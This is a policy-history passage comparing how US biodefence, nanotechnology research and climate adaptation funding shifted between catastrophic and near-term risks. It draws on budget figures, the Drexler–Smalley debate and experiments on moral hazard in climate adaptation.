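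Outbreaks are a better test than budget labels of whether a biodefence programme also serves public health. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, health officials used JYNNEOS, a vaccine the government had bought in case of a smallpox attack. Biodefence policy was less useful against COVID-19, however. *A Primer on Biodefense Data Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, written during the pandemic, agreed with critics that policies designed around biological weapons were poorly suited to the coronavirus. It left open whether the plans were at fault or the government had carried them out badly.

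### Biodefence spending in 2026

The mandate is now much wider than it was in 2004. In July 2026 the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal health department's emergency agency, published its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*. The budget covers drugs, vaccines, tests and stockpiles for civilians, and estimates that $66.9 billion is needed for fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

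About 65% of that is for emerging infectious diseases and for "threat-agnostic" or multi-threat tools, which could help against many dangers, such as drugs that act on whole families of viruses. Pandemic flu has the largest budget of any single threat. Anthrax and smallpox, which dominated the early years, account for $1.40 billion and $2.26 billion, together about 5.5% of the total.

The 65% share depends partly on how ASPR sorted programmes that fit more than one category. It put $2.95 billion for Ebola, Marburg and related viruses under deliberate threats because the government has formally listed them as potential weapons, even though natural outbreaks keep occurring. Moving that money to emerging diseases would raise the share to about 69%. ASPR put new antibiotics under emerging diseases, although some would also be useful after an attack.

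More importantly, the 65% is a share of what the agencies think they need, which they estimated without considering competing priorities. If funding stays at the level proposed for 2026, they will receive $33.5 billion less than that estimate. The 65% comes to about $43 billion, which is more than their total funding would be. Listing many purposes helps to justify a large request but doesn't help anyone decide what to cut. Prashant Yadav, an expert on the supply of medical countermeasures, told CIDRAP for *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026) that divided responsibility prevents the government from setting clear priorities, and that "tough choices" will follow if Congress provides less.

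NIAID has begun to reject the double mandate it defended in 2005. In *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*, Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026) set out a plan to focus on infectious and immune diseases that affect Americans now. Bhattacharya directs NIH, and the other two were also senior officials there. They argue that getting better at treating today's patients is itself a way to prepare for future threats.

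Managers then told staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from NIAID's web pages, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Employees expected both subjects to lose priority in a review of funded projects. Scientific American also reported that Bhattacharya described them as the legacy of Anthony Fauci, the institute's former director, and that some officials feared politics was influencing the choice of research. Signatories of the 2005 letter had voiced a similar fear about the growth of biodefence. In CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, Nahid Bhadelia, an infectious disease physician at Boston University, objected that the issues would remain and the country would be "less prepared" for them.

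Work on near-term disease could end up replacing preparation for catastrophe here. Powers, who co-wrote the plan, became NIAID's director in November, NIH announced in *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026). But web pages are weak evidence of a change in research, and the budget figures don't yet show one. In ASPR's tables, NIH's spending on countermeasures is $2.85 billion for 2025 and $3.50 billion in the president's request for 2026.

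Some of the work may also move to another department instead of ending. The *Interagency Agreement* that NIH and the U.S. Department of War signed in September 2026 lets NIH transfer money to the department for research on countermeasures to pandemic flu, emerging diseases and weapons. In 2005, NIAID warned that academic infectious disease scientists might lose access to such money if it went to another department.

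### Lentzos and the pull of catastrophic risk

While government biodefence was widening towards ordinary disease, a private funder was concentrating on the most extreme scenarios. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for work on global catastrophic biological risks, meaning events such as an engineered pandemic that could kill people on a vast scale. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, criticised this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an article called *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*

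Lentzos pointed out that biosecurity ranges from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents to deliberate attacks, and argued that global catastrophes are among the least likely of these. Yet the new money was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity". Large grants gave a few organisations unusual influence. The funder, unlike a government, did not answer to voters, and it had become powerful faster than academics could study its effects. Lentzos feared that the changes in the field's thinking, research and policy proposals might be irreversible.

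The article continued an argument from *Ignore Bill Gates*, in which Lentzos (2017) objected to a warning about bioterrorism that Gates, another wealthy philanthropist, had given at a security conference. Lentzos thought that terrorists were unlikely to have either the skill or the wish to use a powerful biological weapon, and that talking about them drew attention away from governments, which might have both.

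How much attention a risk should get depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. In Morrison's figures for asteroids, the rarest impacts accounted for most of the expected deaths. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, by 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case for biology and adds that existing work often overlooks disasters of this size. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and recommends careers in reducing these risks, so it is not a neutral source.

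The comparison with asteroids has a weakness, though, because astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen, but there is no record of engineered pandemics to count. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the funder's biosecurity programme, puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% in our lifetimes. His estimate is a personal judgement, and someone who thinks the figure is a thousand times lower could reasonably agree with Lentzos about where the money should go.

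COVID-19 arrived within a year of the article and caused tens of millions of excess deaths, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. It showed that global biological disasters are not far-fetched. It is less useful for judging the engineered and potentially much deadlier pandemics that the funder worries about most.

Lentzos's article drew other objections online. Some readers thought it treated funding as a fixed amount, when the natural request would be for the philanthropy to fund other biosecurity work as well. Others pointed out that every funder steers research, and that governments facing elections every few years tend to neglect long-term and global dangers. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* found that even private donors had given very little towards reducing catastrophic biological risks.

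Lentzos's case is weak on money when judged by the displacement test. Coefficient Giving reports just over $260 million in biosecurity grants in total, about 4% of what the US health department received for medical countermeasures in 2025 alone. There is no obvious reason to think that most of it would otherwise have gone to other biosecurity work, since the funder entered the field because of catastrophic risk.

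The case is stronger for people, because so few specialists work on international biosecurity policy that a few million dollars can change what many of them do. One participant in the online discussion, who had talked to biosecurity researchers, said they were excited to have a major new funder but wary of how suddenly it had changed which research was easiest to fund. Some established researchers had switched to catastrophic risks. Many in the field apparently considered those risks a valid concern, but not one that should overwhelm everything else.

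That is second-hand evidence from a few conversations. Another participant suggested surveying leading biosecurity researchers about how the money had changed their field and whether the change was for the better. The survey could also cover what they would have worked on without the grants. Neither the microbiologists nor NIAID answered that question about their own scientists in 2005.

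## How nanotechnology research dropped its catastrophic scenario

US officials kept buying anthrax and smallpox vaccines after they widened biodefence to cover natural disease. In nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, concern about near-term harm replaced concern about catastrophe. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word, used it for tiny machines that might cure most diseases or destroy life on Earth. Within twenty years, the US government was spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, mostly on materials, electronics and medicine, and the field's safety researchers were studying the toxicity of very small particles.

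### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, set out the original idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", devices that would build an object one molecule at a time by holding each reactive molecule at the exact spot where it should bond. Cells do something similar when they build proteins. Drexler thought assemblers could make almost anything cheaply and cleanly, including more assemblers.

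Machines that copy themselves multiply exponentially. If each took an hour to make one copy, a single machine would become about 17 million in a day and 280 trillion in two days. Drexler warned that such machines might escape control and consume all living things, a scenario he called "grey goo". But he thought the technology was inevitable and argued that its dangers made it urgent for the United States and its allies to develop it first.

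For some years Drexler was the field's main public voice. In June 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee about "molecular nanotechnology", as Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* recounts. His darker scenario reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired*. Drexler had considered self-copying machines a manageable problem, but Joy thought nobody could control them and proposed "relinquishment", giving up some lines of research.

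### What the government meant by nanotechnology

Joy's article came out only months after the unveiling of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) reports that the initiative's budget grew from $270 million at the start to $961 million in 2004. It reached $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

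The initiative defines nanotechnology mainly by size, as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials often have unusual properties. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. This definition doesn't require a machine, so it includes sunscreen with very small particles of titanium dioxide. Other products on sale by 2015 included faster computer processors, lighter car parts and stain-resistant clothes.

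The number of papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 23,015 in 2003. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute part of the growth to real technical advances and part to researchers who renamed existing work to attract funding.

Jones (2011), a physicist who took part, points out in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that materials science, semiconductor physics and the chemistry of fine particles were all well established before governments grouped them together. He adds that a Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had used the word "nanotechnology" for precision machining in 1974. Most of these researchers had never worked on assemblers, so they had no such work to abandon, and it would be too simple to say that they stole Drexler's field. Drexler's programme lost the name, and with it a claim on the new money, but it did not lose a federal budget,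 because the initiative had never explicitly endorsed it. By 2003 Drexler was calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

That year, a draft of the law in which Congress formally authorized the initiative called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, reported that the final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly". It also reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

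In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as water does when it freezes into ice crystals. Chemists already used it, so there was little point in asking whether it was feasible. It is also a poor substitute for molecular manufacturing, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with a million parts comes out perfect 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's machines were supposed to avoid this problem by controlling where each molecule went.

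### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley had spent a decade campaigning for a national research programme. In an official report on the social effects of nanotechnology, he called self-copying robots an "impossible, childish fantasy" and urged that the programme go forward. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, reproduced the passage in *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*.

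Smalley gave two technical objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001:

- Fat fingers: a chemical reaction involves many atoms, and controlling each one would take a separate "finger". Fingers are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit into so small a space.
- Sticky fingers: an atom would tend to bond to the finger that held it, so the machine could not reliably let go.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* published it that December, along with three further letters between him and Smalley, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by the journalist Rudy Baum (2003). Drexler said he had never proposed picking up single atoms. He argued that the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine only has to bring two molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes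 do without fingers.

Smalley used the comparison with enzymes to raise a new objection. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, and living things cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern industry depends on. An assembler that used enzymes therefore could not build a radio or a laser. If it used something else, Drexler needed to explain what chemistry would do an enzyme's job without water.

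Drexler answered that the comparison was only an analogy. He now described a desktop factory that used conveyors and positioning arms instead of enzymes or roaming robots. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, so many unwanted reactions can occur. A machine could prevent most of them by keeping reactive molecules apart until they met at the right place and angle. If a step still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the angle, the molecules or the design.

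Smalley thought that positioning molecules gave too little control over how they reacted. During a reaction, all the nearby atoms shift together in a complicated way, and a robot arm can push in only a few directions. Pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Smalley suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short".

Drexler had a good answer to the claim about single atoms. Smalley's last objection was harder to answer because it concerned how many reactions would work in practice, and Drexler's case rested on calculations. But Smalley overstated the point about water. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review of the initiative that Congress had requested, notes that the proteins that produce oxygen in photosynthesis do not work in a watery environment. It also describes an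 experiment in which researchers carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with the tip of a microscope. The experiment was evidence that some reactions can be controlled mechanically, but it fell far short of showing that a factory could work this way.

Each man also accused the other of endangering public support. Smalley wrote that scientists should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare people away from nanotechnology, and he ended the exchange by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children". Drexler replied that false assurances would fail sooner or later and expose Smalley's colleagues to a "destructive backlash". Neither man offered any evidence for his prediction about public opinion, and neither prediction was relevant to whether assemblers would work. Both could have been right, since a field can lose support because of a frightening story or a reassurance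 that people stop believing.

### Who could speak for the field

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for efforts to separate real science from whatever its defenders want to exclude. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, found that both Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley did this in their debate. Deciding whose research counted as nanotechnology affected funding, legislation and public support, so both men had much to gain from a definition that suited them.

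Kaplan and Radin's more original claim is that the people who ran the magazine feature were also shaping the field. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications like this magazine, which have close ties to scientific journals but also address other readers. In their account, the feature turned a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposing views. This attracted readers and influenced research agendas, but it left little room for intermediate positions, such as the view that machines might one day build some things molecule by molecule but never cheaply enough to matter.

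Critics also set Drexler's work apart from mainstream research by likening it to science fiction. In 1996 Gary Stix of *Scientific American* compared Drexler's writing to the novels of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. But *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) shows that the mainstream used similar storytelling to cover the gap between what it could do and what it promised. The government's brochure, for example, was called "Shaping the World Atom by Atom".

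Credentials helped decide who was believed. Jones notes that Drexler had a doctorate from MIT but had never belonged to any of the relevant scientific communities, and that other scientists had mostly not examined the details of his technical work. Smalley had a Nobel Prize and a laboratory. By 2004 Drexler was complaining that young researchers had been told molecular manufacturing would threaten their careers, according to Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004).

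That June, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) tried to get rid of the scenario himself. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that factories that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering a runaway machine would need. He called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" that had hampered debate and provoked other scientists into false denials. He said that if he could start again, he would still describe the risks but would choose a duller name and talk about desktop factories from the beginning.

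Drexler's version of the distraction argument was unusual. He thought concern about an unlikely accident had drawn attention away from a more serious danger, rather than from everyday harm. The more serious danger was what governments and others might deliberately do with such powerful technology, including making weapons. By then, however, the public and many scientists associated him with the accident scenario.

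### The toxicity of small particles

Mainstream nanotechnology soon had its own danger. A substance that is harmless in larger pieces may damage cells when it is finely divided, because chemical reactions happen at surfaces and small particles have far more surface for their weight. A gram of round particles 20 nanometres across has 100 times the surface area of a gram of the same material in particles 2,000 nanometres across.

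Physics Today reported early findings that fullerenes, the molecules Smalley had helped discover, collected in the brains of fish. ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, called for a moratorium on making engineered nanoparticles until safety standards existed. Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard said that "no one with half a brain" took grey goo seriously, and that turning the public against nanotechnology was "the biggest danger we face in this field".

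Toxicity was an easier danger for the field to accept. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice, wanted to avoid the mistakes of companies that had dismissed public concern about genetically modified crops. Colvin could test whether a particle was toxic and had found a simple way to make fullerenes harmless. Colvin said this kind of work did not threaten nanotechnology but made it "more powerful."

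Safety research grew, though it is hard to say by how much. Officially reported funding rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, when it was about 5% of all federal nanotechnology research, according to GAO's *Improved Performance Information Needed for Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2012). GAO doubted these figures because agencies had not always counted in the same way and 18% of the 2010 projects it reviewed were not clearly aimed at safety risks. Physics Today reported that 11% of the 2004 budget, or about $106 million, went to research on health and the environment. The apparent fall to $38 million two years later probably reflects a narrower category.

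The latest figures, from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), use a different category, "responsible development", so they do not continue the series that GAO examined. The table shows spending in this category, in millions of dollars, for the three agencies that spent the most on it in 2024 and for the whole initiative. NIOSH is the federal institute that studies workplace hazards.

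| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 19.1 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| NIOSH | 10.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| All responsible development | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |
| All nanotechnology research | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 |
| Responsible development as a share | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The White House proposed cutting funding for responsible development by 68% from its 2025 level, compared with 32% for the initiative as a whole. Congress may have provided a different amount, but the proposal shows that work on near-term harm can also be an early target for cuts.

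Researchers have not resolved the question of toxicity either. In 2009 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, set out to clear up doubts about the safety of nanomaterials. Its report *Assessing health and environmental risks of nanoparticles* (2018) calls that aim "far too demanding" for such a young science. GAO found that nanomaterials vary too much for general conclusions, although scientists can assess a particular use of a particular material.

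The new safety research did not help with the old question, because testing titanium dioxide on cells does not show whether a machine could copy itself. The widened asteroid search, by contrast, still served its original aim, since a telescope built to find asteroids 140 m across also finds the larger ones that first worried astronomers. Checking whether the new work still serves the original aim is also useful for judging the changes of scope at public AI institutes.

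### Was the scenario wrong, or awkward?

Replacing grey goo with other concerns was a loss only if grey goo deserved attention. Scientists may have dropped it because the scenario was mistaken or because it threatened their funding.

Part of the difficulty is that grey goo depends on three separate claims:

- machines could build large objects by positioning molecules
- someone could make such a machine that copied itself out of control
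- someone actually would

Smalley rejected the first claim, on which the other two depend. Drexler accepted the first, said that no physical law ruled out the second, and by 2004 saw no reason for anyone to spend years of effort on the third. A scientist could therefore dismiss grey goo and still think molecular manufacturing worth studying.

Some of the history supports the view that critics simply thought Drexler was wrong. Garfinkel (1990) challenged the technical basis for Drexler's ideas ten years before the initiative existed, and Stix's article also predates it, so critics did not invent their doubts to protect the initiative's budget. Drexler said that researchers studying molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-copying machines more than a decade before 2004.

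Bennett and Sarewitz make the clearest case that scientists rejected the scenario because it was awkward for them. They argue that if uncontrollable self-copying machines were possible, Joy's proposal to give up some research would be sensible. Scientists could not accept that, so "self-replication must be deemed impossible". They admit that this is speculation, based on how long and how energetically scientists attacked the idea. Jones, who was closer to events, agrees that fear of grey goo gave mainstream researchers a "strong stimulus" to say in public that Drexler's vision was impossible. The NanoBusiness Alliance's lobbying to stop a study also fits this reading, since a group confident that the study would discredit Drexler had little reason to oppose it.

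A frightening scenario can attract funding. Fear of anthrax brought biodefence more than a billion dollars a year, and Drexler hoped that fear of foreign assemblers would do the same for molecular manufacturing. But grey goo was much harder for the initiative's supporters to use as an argument for money because, unlike asteroids or anthrax attacks, it would have come from the field itself.

Supporters were also selective about which speculation they rejected. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found that enthusiasts often described nanotechnology as both world-changing and nothing very new. Smalley looked forward to computers connected directly to the brain. This double standard is weak evidence that supporters rejected the catastrophic scenario because it was awkward, since Smalley could reject assemblers and still believe, without contradiction,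 in distant benefits that did not require them.

The National Research Council's review is the best independent evidence on the science. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the committee decided to consider molecular manufacturing. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term vision. The Foresight Institute welcomed this in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

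The review supported neither Smalley's claim that molecular manufacturing was impossible nor Drexler's case for a large engineering programme. It did not estimate the chance of a runaway machine. The review and Drexler's own change of mind suggest that scientists had good reasons to stop worrying about an accidental grey goo, but that they dismissed molecular manufacturing more firmly than the evidence justified. They may have done so because they found the subject awkward.

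Better evidence would come from the experiments the committee recommended and from private records. Repeated failures to control more than a few simple reactions would support Smalley. Letters and minutes from the initiative's planners might show whether they discussed chemistry or public relations when they decided what to leave out. Grant reviews would be especially useful. If reviewers rejected proposals on molecular manufacturing as too speculative but approved equally untested ideas that hadn't raised fears, Bennett and Sarewitz would have a much stronger case.

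## Whether near-term relief weakens the main aim: climate adaptation

In nanotechnology, work on near-term harm replaced work on the original concern and did nothing to address it. A related fear in climate policy is that helping people cope with a danger will weaken the effort to prevent it. Mitigation limits climate change itself, mainly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions, while adaptation reduces the damage from changes that happen anyway. One example of adaptation, from The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*, is Miami's plan to spend $400–500 million on raising flood-prone streets and other steps against rising seas. Raising streets does nothing to slow sea-level rise, and people who feel safer might care less about emissions. Researchers call this moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

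### The taboo on adaptation

Policymakers in the 1980s considered adaptation an important option, as Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) recalled in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature*. By the 1990s many environmentalists saw it as a distraction. Al Gore, later US vice-president, opposed it in his book *Earth in the Balance*. *The Economist* wrote that environmentalists saw adaptation as similar to putting out a fire on the Titanic, desirable but less urgent than changing course. Gore eventually told the magazine that he had been wrong to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" (quoted in Pielke, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*).

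The fear that adaptation would weaken efforts to cut emissions was reasonable at the time. Governments had barely begun making cuts, and anyone who wanted to avoid the cost could propose adaptation instead. Adaptation also sounded like giving up on preventing climate change.

The 1992 UN climate convention mentions adaptation several times, but it defines climate change as change that human activity causes. In *Misdefining "climate change"*, Pielke (2005) argued that this definition created a bias against adaptation. For example, a poor country on a stormy coast needs strong buildings whether or not warming makes hurricanes worse, but under the convention only the extra damage from warming is a climate problem. The country would have to work out how much of the damage was extra, which is very hard.

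Pielke, Prins and colleagues argued that past emissions had made some warming unavoidable, and that damage would grow anyway as more people moved to exposed coasts. They thought resilient societies and sustainable development would protect people better than emissions cuts alone, according to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*.

Research on adaptation had fallen behind too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for the UN, wrote in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) that the literature on what adaptation could achieve was less developed than that on mitigation. The taboo may be partly to blame, but adaptation is also harder to study because the answers differ from place to place.

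That uncertainty is also an argument against relying on adaptation. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) points out that nobody can predict local changes well enough to know what adaptations people will need, so nobody can assume that adapting will be cheaper than cutting emissions. It concludes that governments should do both.

Governments in the UN climate talks gradually adopted that position. In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for mitigation and adaptation in developing countries. On paper, the Paris Agreement of 2015 widened the aims of the talks, because it set a global goal on adaptation alongside its limits on warming. In 2021 governments urged rich countries to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, and in 2025, at the COP30 climate conference in Brazil, they called for efforts to triple it by 2035.

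### Does learning about adaptation reduce support for cutting emissions?

Psychologists have two competing predictions. People who hear about adaptation may decide that the problem is under control and lose interest in prevention (risk compensation), or they may realise that flooding and drought could affect them and become more willing to prevent climate change (risk salience).

In a 2014 experiment, 800 people in the UK read about either ways to cut emissions or ways to cope with the effects of climate change. The researchers then measured six attitudes, including support for mitigation policies and whether people felt less need for mitigation if the government adapted. On average, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the six. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could easily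 have missed a smaller one.

The averages hid a difference among people who worried little about climate change. In this group, those who read about adaptation were more likely to believe climate change was real, more willing to act and more supportive of mitigation policies than those who read about mitigation. This is the opposite of what the taboo predicts, though the experiment had no group that read neither text.

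Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, 2015) found no sign in two experiments that discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation. In the first, people read an article about a new irrigation technology. Different versions described it as a way to use water efficiently, to reduce emissions or to cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than moderates who read the others. The second experiment, about air conditioning, did not reproduce this result.

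In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (2018), Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash showed 2,000 Americans an invented newspaper article about a proposed petrol tax and varied what it said about the cost of adapting to climate change. Information about those costs did not weaken support for the tax and, if anything, strengthened it. But the article presented adaptation as an expense, which could make prevention look like good value. An article about how well sea walls work might have had a different effect.

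*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (2025) describes a similar test on 513 Norwegian fruit and vegetable growers, who have more at stake than most survey participants. Growers watched an animated video about either mitigation or adaptation. The study then measured their support for mitigation policies in farming and whether they planted cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests. The adaptation video had a significant positive effect.

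*The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* (Jia, Tian and Liu, 2021) comes closest to an opposite result. In its first experiment, 600 Chinese students rated the risk of climate change before and after reading about new green technologies. Their ratings fell by 2.23 points when the article presented the technologies as adaptation, 2.79 when it presented them as mitigation, and 2.42 when it did not mention climate change. On average, then, the adaptation message reduced concern no more than the others did. It reduced concern more than the mitigation message among students who had first written about their lives a year ahead, but less among those who had written about the next day.

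The table of published averages also probably contains an error. In all six groups of students, the score for actual behaviour in the third experiment is exactly 5.50 higher than the score for feeling reassured in the first. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount in every group, so these results deserve little weight until someone explains the pattern.

A better reason for caution is that reading about adaptation is different from doing it. Jia and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Elke Weber, who found that American farmers who had already changed their crops or methods because of the climate were less supportive of government action to limit climate change. Adapting may have reduced their support, which would be moral hazard, or farmers who prefer to solve problems themselves may also tend to dislike government.

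Surveys mostly find that the same people support both adaptation and emissions cuts. *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015) found that in two European samples of 616 and 309 people, those willing to cut emissions were also willing to prepare for climate impacts, and for similar reasons. In the United States, however, Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) found that Republicans supported adaptation more than mitigation. Adaptation can therefore bring people who oppose emissions cuts into a coalition, but they may join only for the adaptation.

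Geoengineering is a harder test of moral hazard because it is meant to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air, so it might make emissions cuts seem unnecessary. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people. For the most part, people shown messages about geoengineering were as willing to support a large environmental charity as those shown ordinary climate messages.

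The fear that ordinary people will lose interest in prevention therefore has little support. The experiments don't test whether a government that has paid for sea walls will put less effort into closing coal plants, or whether an oil company can use adaptation to argue for delay. These concerns are more serious, and testing them requires evidence from budgets and negotiations.

### Cleaner air and other co-benefits

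A co-benefit is a good side effect of mitigation, such as the cleaner air that comes from burning less coal. Unlike adaptation, it needs no separate budget. According to Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026), the World Health Organization estimated in November 2026 that pricing fossil fuels to reflect their damage to health could cut emissions and save 1.2 million lives a year through cleaner air.

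Bain, Milfont, Kashima and colleagues (2016), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries about what else would happen if society acted on climate change. Expecting development, such as economic growth, or a more caring community was linked to willingness to act about as strongly as believing that climate change is important. The links were similar among people who doubted that climate change was real. The link with development varied in strength between countries, while the link with a caring community appeared in all of them. The survey also covered cleaner air and less disease, which had weaker links to willingness to act.

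The survey measured what people already believed, so it can't show that telling them about co-benefits would change what they do. People who are keen to act may also expect more good to come from acting.

Co-benefits can weaken the main aim if there is a cheaper way to get them. A filter on a coal plant's chimney removes much of the soot but none of the carbon dioxide. A campaign that wins support only by promising clean air could end up with filters instead of lower carbon emissions.

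### How much money goes to adaptation

Climate finance is the money that developed countries provide or raise for mitigation and adaptation in developing ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that adaptation's share rose from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then fell to about 25% in 2023 and 2024. Mitigation received nearly two thirds in 2024, and projects serving both aims received the rest.

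Adaptation funding grew even though its share fell. In 2020 it was about $28 billion, or 34% of the $83.3 billion total. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports that adaptation received $34.7 billion of the 2024 total. Adaptation therefore got only about $6 billion of the $53 billion increase. If either aim has been crowding out the other since 2020, adaptation is the one being crowded out.

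Large projects can distort these shares. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, found that one high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar power and small local grids in developing countries. They also found that most official figures record money promised rather than paid. Of the $101.6 billion in public climate finance reported for 2024, they could trace $60.4 billion in payments, though some of the rest will be paid later.

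Estimates of adaptation finance vary with what people count. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, compares adaptation funding with needs each year and titled the 2026 edition *Ready? Not*, according to allAfrica's *UNEP Warns Developing Countries Face Widening Climate Adaptation Funding Crisis* (2026). Oxfam (2026), in *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by around $100 billion*, counted only the part of each loan that amounts to a gift and marked down projects it thought had little to do with climate.

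| Adaptation in developing countries | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2024, including private money | 34.7 |
| UNEP, 2024, public money from abroad | 28.2–31.7 |
| Oxfam, "true value" in 2024 | 15–18 |
| UNEP, estimated need by 2035 | 305 |

The need for adaptation finance is roughly ten times the amount UNEP counted in 2024, and public finance had grown by only $1 billion in a year. Even if governments triple public finance by 2035, UNEP expects it to cover 20–29% of the need after inflation. The estimate of need excludes what private companies will need for themselves, which could double the total.

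### Was the money added or moved?

Rich countries promised in 1992, and again in 2009, that climate aid would be "new and additional", but they never agreed on what it should be additional to. *How Much Climate ODA Is New and Additional?*, from the think tank Center for Global Development, shows how much the answer depends on the definition. Aid of the kinds that could pay for climate work was about 0.25% of donors' national income in both 2009 and 2021, so by that measure none of the climate aid was additional. In dollars, however, aid of those kinds had grown by about $40 billion, enough to cover almost 90% of the climate aid reported for 2021.

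A later analysis by the same think tank compared public climate finance in 2022, which was $94.2 billion, with the growth in total public development finance since 2009, which was only $67.2 billion. About $27 billion of the climate finance must therefore have come from existing aid, as Gabbatiss (2024) explained in *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by 'relabelling existing aid'*. *That's not new money*, a report by the charity CARE, used a stricter test and counted only 6% of climate finance from 2011 to 2018 as additional to what rich countries had already promised in aid.

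Adaptation money that comes from existing aid was not necessarily taken from another project, because a donor can relabel a stronger bridge it already planned to build as adaptation. *Where has the money come from to finance rising climate ambition?* found that most of the growth in climate finance between 2009 and 2019 came from donors classifying more of their energy and transport projects as climate work. It found no sign that they had cut aid to sectors less connected to climate.

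Ordinary development projects are especially easy to relabel as adaptation because much adaptation work resembles them. Wood and Leng found in *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* that the share of Australian aid projects described as adaptation had risen quickly since 2019, although total aid had not grown.

Some adaptation money was therefore new, some was diverted from other aid, and some was existing aid relabelled. The relabelling has damaged trust. Harjeet Singh of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative, a campaign group, accused rich countries of "creative accounting". Their failure to reach $100 billion by the 2020 deadline had already angered developing countries. None of these analyses suggests that adaptation took money from mitigation. Any money taken from other causes most likely came from health, education or other development work.

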